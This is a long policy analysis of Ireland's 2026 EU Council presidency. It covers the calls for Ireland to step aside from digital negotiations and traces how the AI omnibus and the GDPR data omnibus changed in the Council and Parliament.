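Ireland was due to take over the Council presidency on 1 July 2026. In February, The Irish Times (2026) reported that Meta had asked the Irish government to use its term to seek to pause the AI Act and scrap a law against addictive features such as infinite scrolling. In April, *Ireland's Upcoming EU Presidency Puts its Big Tech Dependence in Spotlight* (Carolan, 2026) described the tension between Ireland's reliance on large technology companies and its duty to act as a neutral chair. By 26 May, the news site EUobserver had published an interview arguing that Ireland should step aside from regulating these companies because of a conflict of interest.

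Ryan set out the full argument on 30 June in the Guardian and in the Irish Examiner's *Ireland is big tech's lapdog*. The country that holds the EU presidency chairs the meetings and largely controls their pace, so it can advance some subjects and neglect others. Cyprus, which held the presidency before Ireland, had used it to put mutual defence on the agenda. Ryan argued that Ireland could not be trusted with this power over technology policy because large technology firms had captured its state and economy.

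He began with tax. Three US firms paid almost half of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, and in 2022 Ireland collected nearly five times as much corporate tax per person as France or Germany. Irish economists generally identify the three firms as Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, so the first figure overstates the technology industry's share. Even so, a government that depends this heavily on a few companies has an obvious reason to keep them happy.

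Ryan's historical evidence was a leaked Facebook memo about Ireland's previous presidency, in 2013, when the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Facebook executives met the prime minister, Enda Kenny, to complain about the planned rules. They left believing he had promised to use Ireland's "significant influence" to help the company, and senior politicians gave a dinner to discuss how else Ireland might assist. The memo is good evidence of what Facebook wanted and thought it had obtained, but weaker evidence of what Kenny promised. It is weaker still as evidence of what Ireland achieved, because EU governments did not agree their position on the GDPR until 2015. Ryan also wrote that Ireland used the presidency to push for the rule that gives a company's home regulator the lead. The Commission had already proposed a similar rule in January 2012.

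The other evidence concerned the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Niamh Sweeney, its newest commissioner, was previously Meta's senior lobbyist in Ireland. Helen Dixon, who led the DPC until 2024, had just started working for the law firm that represents Meta in ongoing cases against it. Under Dixon, the DPC went to court to overturn a European Data Protection Board decision ordering it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data. The DPC lost, but Ryan says the case delayed the start of an investigation by a year.

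The DPC is independent of the government, and only the government holds the presidency, so a slow regulator does not by itself prove that ministers would chair a meeting unfairly. Ryan links the two through the appointments, since the government runs the process that selects the commissioners. He said that nobody had checked whether Sweeney was bound by one of the agreements that Meta uses to stop former employees from criticising it. That would be a serious omission, but Ryan did not show that Sweeney had signed one. Sweeney is also one of three commissioners and does not chair the DPC.

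Finally, Ryan pointed to the foreign minister, Helen McEntee, who in June had posted a photograph of herself with a Meta lobbyist after they discussed the presidency's priorities. He wrote that if Ireland refused to step aside, the German, French and other governments should pressure it, as some had after the banking crisis.

On 9 July more than fifty academics made the same demand in an open letter, which Trinity College Dublin hosts as the AI Accountability Lab's *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*. They included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Ryan signed as an adjunct professor at University College Dublin, and Culloty signed too. Much of the letter's evidence about data protection, including the lawsuit, Sweeney's appointment and McEntee's meeting, also appears in Ryan's article.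 The letter has no named drafter.

The academics also raised corporate tax, another subject the EU was renegotiating. They cited the €13 billion in back taxes that the Commission ordered Apple to pay in 2016, a decision the EU's courts upheld in 2024. They proposed that Lithuania, next in line for the presidency, should run the negotiations on both subjects. Newspapers in more than a dozen countries covered the letter, which gave the campaign far more attention outside Ireland than the committee hearing had.

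### The replies, and the outcome

Ireland did not step aside. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said this was the country's eighth presidency and that it had a strong record as an "independent, honest broker", a phrase the prime minister, Micheál Martin, also used. The government had also consulted the public on its priorities and published a report on the nearly 500 submissions. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group whose founder signed the academics' letter, praised this openness but said it could not settle who should lead the talks. McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament, took a middle position. He wrote that Ireland should use the presidency to put citizens ahead of large technology firms, which assumes that it would still chair the talks.

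The most developed reply came from a journalist, Scott (2026), who argued in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set* that Ireland's priorities closely followed those of the Commission under Ursula von der Leyen. He said that anyone who disliked the shift from making rules to promoting AI should complain to the Commission. He added that nobody had made similar calls for France to withdraw when it chaired talks on farm policy in 2022, although it is the EU's largest agricultural producer and gains most from the subsidies.

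Scott is right about where the policy came from, and other governments supported it more strongly than Ireland did. In February, EDRi's Ella Jakubowska told another Irish parliamentary committee that Germany and France were pushing deregulation harder, according to VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy on Irish role, AI harms and 'hallucinations' in law* (2026). This is awkward for the recusal demand because the claim came from one of ICCL's closest allies, and a different chair would have faced the same pressure from the two largest member states.

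But Ryan was also concerned about how a chair uses its control over the pace of talks and the compromises reached, and much of the data omnibus was still undecided. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, Cyprus had failed to broker an agreement among the governments, several of which had doubts about the definition of personal data and the cookie rules. The French comparison shows that the EU tolerates presidencies with strong national interests, so Ireland's position is normal, though still not neutral. Unlike France, Ireland was chairing talks on a law that its own regulator enforces against the largest companies on behalf of the whole EU.

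Mark Dempsey of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and Anna Marchese of Columbia University answered Scott in August in *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2026). They reported that the number of signatories had grown to nearly a hundred, and said that the appearance of a conflict of interest damages trust in public institutions as much as a real one. They gave the example of photographs, published shortly after the academics' letter, of Burke dining with Meta executives at the US ambassador's residence in Dublin to discuss the presidency's digital agenda.

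They also had new figures on Ireland's dependence. In its first country-by-country report, published on 30 June, Microsoft reported a pre-tax profit of $47 billion in Ireland. This was about $7 million per employee there, compared with $375,000 per employee worldwide.

Dempsey and Marchese accepted that Ireland would remain in the chair and proposed that the European Parliament set up a special committee to monitor the negotiations. It would take evidence from regulators, companies and independent experts, as Parliament's earlier committees did after the Panama Papers and the revelations about Pegasus spyware. A committee would be easier to get than recusal because it would not need Ireland's consent. It would also cover the Commission and the other governments, which, according to Jakubowska, were the source of much of the pressure for deregulation.

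## What became of the two bills?

The AI omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it, and it kept the longest of the proposed delays. The data omnibus has moved more slowly and changed more. In October 2026 the Council rejected the proposed new definition of personal data but agreed to write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR. Parliament has not yet settled its position.

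### The AI omnibus

The timing helped the Commission, because the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and rejecting the bill would have left companies to comply without the technical standards. In March the EU's national leaders called for an AI omnibus by July and agreement on every other omnibus by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026).

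Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The governments' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, and Parliament planned to vote in June (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval in late June, and the law took effect in July.

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible start dates, but lawmakers made them fixed, which makes planning easier for companies. Lawmakers also kept the permanent exemption for systems already on the market.

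Lawmakers did undo some of the Commission's changes. Providers who judge their own system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it. Generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, two months less than the Commission had proposed. Parliament and the Council also banned "nudification" tools, which remove clothing from pictures of real people. McNamara, who helped negotiate the agreement, is proudest of this ban.

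But the agreement also exempts products covered by the EU's machinery law from the direct effect of the AI Act, subject to safeguards, and keeps the simpler paperwork for small mid-caps. ICCL's joint letter had opposed three changes to the AI Act. Lawmakers scaled back the weakening of the transparency rules but kept the later start and the concessions based on company size.

The delay may have changed little inside companies so far. The Compliance Institute, an Irish professional body, surveyed 114 senior compliance staff in financial services. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 49 per cent were continuing their work on AI governance regardless. Another 14 per cent welcomed the extension because they were behind schedule, and only 4 per cent had slowed or paused. Banks and insurers are used to heavy regulation, so makers of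 recruitment software may have reacted differently.

### Cyprus removes the main GDPR changes

Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026 and soon removed much of what ICCL and its allies opposed in the data omnibus. Its first draft left out the new definition of personal data and the Commission's power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed both deletions. The second draft, dated 15 April, dropped Article 88c, the clause on legitimate interest for AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated the effect, since companies could still have relied on the GDPR's general rule on legitimate interest.

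In June, the Cypriot presidency explained its choices to the other governments in a note titled *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The presidency accepted that the Commission's definition could relieve companies of some obligations. But whether data was personal would then depend on the abilities and organisation of each company that held it. It thought this would weaken safeguards and make the regulators' work considerably more complex.

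It objected that the safeguards in Article 88c largely repeated duties already in the GDPR. It also argued that naming one legal ground for AI would suggest that this ground ranked above the others, and might prejudge the balancing step in individual cases. Several governments also wanted the GDPR to stay neutral between technologies. The June draft therefore mentioned AI only in a recital, as an example of something that may count as a legitimate interest.

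The lack of an impact assessment made all of this harder. Many governments raised it repeatedly, above all for the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies. Riekeles and Ryan had made the same complaint in November 2025.

Supporters of reform thought Cyprus had conceded too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, a blog run by the International Center for Law and Economics, describes the loss of the new definition as regrettable and the loss of the Commission's power over pseudonymised data as worse. It argues that regulators resist any limit to the concept of personal data, so a new definition would achieve little while they still applied it.

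### Ireland restores the AI clause

Ireland took over the Council presidency from Cyprus on 1 July. On 21 September, noyb's *AI* (2026) made public a leaked Irish draft that restored the AI clause as Article 88bis. Industry had been asking for this. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), also from September, called the removal of Article 88c one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's proposal. Its signatories said that a recital did not give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret it in different ways.

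The draft seemed to confirm the concerns of those who had wanted Ireland to step aside, because a country that hosts the largest AI companies had restored the provision those companies wanted most. But Germany had asked for a similar change, as the German proposal published by noyb shows, and noyb itself wrote of wide informal agreement among governments. Ireland drafted the text but could not have passed the clause without the support of a large majority of the other countries. A different chair might have resisted longer, as Cyprus did, or given way to the same pressure.

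Germany pushed hardest for looser rules. In March it asked to exclude smaller companies, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities from the GDPR, according to its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). In late September it halted a vote on the data omnibus to promote a version of this idea. Ströbele Romero reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that observers thought the plan was unrealistic and that even some of Germany's allies did not support it.

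Other governments disliked the AI clause. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and then to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the clause would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and more freedom for websites to repeat their cookie requests, rather than more privacy. It also complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of its plans.

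### What the Council agreed

The Council's text leaves the definition of personal data unchanged and instead puts part of the Commission's idea into a new Article 25a (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Under this article, pseudonymised data is not personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. If the recipient passes it to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. A contractor that handles the data for another company always remains under the GDPR. The EDPB, not the Commission, would explain what adequate pseudonymisation requires.

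This is narrower than the Commission's definition, which covered any information and any holder, and closer to the Court's ruling on the Single Resolution Board and Deloitte. Still, a company that buys coded data could escape the GDPR under either version.

Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. Companies would need safeguards, and people would have the right to object under the GDPR's existing Article 21.

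The social network that wants to train a chatbot on ten years of posts could cite the new Article 88bis for posts about holidays and football. On Cornelißen's reading, it would still have to pass the balancing step, because the article relies on the general rule that contains that step. The network could still refuse a user's objection on compelling grounds, whereas the Commission proposed an unconditional right to object. In this respect, the Council's text protects users less than the bill ICCL campaigned against.

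The Council is stricter than the Commission about the posts on illness. The network could not deliberately collect them, and would have to delete any it found. The Commission would have excused it from deleting them if that took disproportionate effort. The Council would excuse it only if deletion were technically impossible, so the expense of re-engineering the model would not seem to be enough. If deletion is impossible, the network would have to keep the information out of the chatbot's answers and away from third parties.

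An outside laboratory that received the posts in coded form would be exempt from the GDPR only if it could not identify the writers. If it was training the chatbot on the network's behalf, the GDPR would apply even if it could not identify them.

The Council also dropped the plan for automatic browser signals, which would have let people refuse cookies once for all websites. In June the Cypriot presidency had called the plan the only element of the bill that aimed to give users concrete simplification. Digital rights groups also liked it, but France and Germany opposed it. Websites would still have to let people refuse with one click, but could ask again after four months instead of the six the Commission proposed. They could measure their own audiences anonymously without consent, but would still need consent to track people across sites.

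The Council kept the Commission's looser rules on reporting data breaches. It would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests from people to see their data. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) described a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

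### "Digital expropriation"

Two days after the vote, noyb called the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its founder, Max Schrems, said the profits of AI companies would typically outweigh the right to privacy. In noyb's reading, the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI prevails. This would apply even to people who were never the company's customers, and to messages they wrote decades ago. noyb also says the safeguards add nothing, because the right to object and the general duty to comply with the GDPR would apply even if Article 88bis did not mention them.

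The criticism of the safeguards is sound. Cyprus had said much the same about the longer list in Article 88c, and the Council has now shortened that list without making it more demanding. The claim about automatic permission goes too far if the balancing step remains, as Cornelißen believes. But Cyprus had also warned that a clause on AI could prejudge that step. The clause is more likely to make the balancing test easier for companies to pass than to abolish it. A social network could tell a regulator that lawmakers had already approved its purpose, which would make it harder for the regulator to refuse.

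Schrems also predicted that the largest US companies would gain most because few European firms have as much data or capital. Ryan had made the same argument a year earlier. Ryan and ICCL had apparently not commented publicly on the October text by early December.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council describes the same clause as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data". Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, said the changes would reduce administrative burdens while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". "Clarification" fairly describes the effect on companies that already train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but it less accurately describes the effect on the public, who lose the stronger right to object that the Commission had offered in exchange.

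Those who wanted reform got their main request on AI, a statutory basis for training. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) had counted this as a gain because uncertainty had held back European developers. But even business lawyers were divided. Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster had argued that the Commission's original provisions on AI training would create more problems than they solved.

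In the Compliance Institute's survey, 64 per cent of respondents opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent, and 20 per cent supported it. The result is notable because the respondents' employers might benefit from such use. But the GDPR already allows it in some cases, and respondents who thought the idea was entirely new may have been more inclined to reject it.

### Parliament's turn

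Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Aura Salla, the former Meta lobbyist whose appointment several groups challenged, shares responsibility for the bill with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft.

The two negotiators disagree about the basic aim. Kaljurand says she will accept no compromise on data protection and doubts that weaker rights would make Europe more competitive. Salla wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She accuses the social democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. She would also like European data to stay with European companies, or at least for US companies to pay for it. She therefore shares some of Ryan's concern about US dominance but draws the opposite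 conclusion about the law.

Campaigners have tried to show voters these divisions. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the website with the results, gives the Greens +17 and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each. The scores depend on noyb's view of which amendments protect privacy.

Ireland's presidency will end before a trilogue can start, and Lithuania will then hold the presidency until the end of June 2027. The delay will give the academics who wanted Lithuania to run the digital negotiations part of what they asked for, but Lithuania will have to defend a position that the governments agreed under Ireland.

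### What the campaign obtained

The table compares the main demands of ICCL and its allies with the adopted AI omnibus and the Council's position on the data omnibus, which may still change.

| Demand | AI omnibus | Data omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Leave substantive reform to a proper review | Law since July 2026, without a full impact assessment | Negotiations continue, without a full impact assessment |
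| Keep the definition of personal data | Not affected | Wording kept, but coded data may not be personal for some recipients |
| No privilege for AI companies under the GDPR | Not affected | Legitimate interest for AI written into the law, with the ordinary right to object |
| No delay or weaker transparency in the AI Act | High-risk duties delayed by 12 to 16 months; registration restored; shorter delay for marking AI output | Not affected |
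| No exemptions based on company size | Simpler documentation extended to small mid-caps | Commission to report on whether the duties are proportionate for smaller firms |
| Ireland should not chair the talks | Agreed under Cyprus | Council position agreed under Ireland; trilogue due under Lithuania |

The campaign's clearest success was on the definition of personal data, but many others wanted the same result. The regulators rejected the new wording in February, when governments were already opposing it. Cyprus justified deleting the wording by citing the Court's case law, the views of most governments and the risk of legal uncertainty.

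ICCL, noyb and EDRi also fought the AI clause, but the regulators had called it unnecessary rather than dangerous, and both Germany and industry wanted it. Cyprus removed the clause, but Ireland put it back. Lawmakers restored the registration duty in the AI Act, which again had the regulators' support. Campaigners did best where regulators firmly agreed with them, which suggests that their own pressure seldom decided the outcome in the Council.

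A few provisions are weak evidence, and campaigners may have influenced governments in ways that official papers don't record. The campaigners' letters made the definition of personal data controversial before the regulators had published their opinion or the governments had exchanged drafts, which may have made it easier for governments with doubts to voice them.
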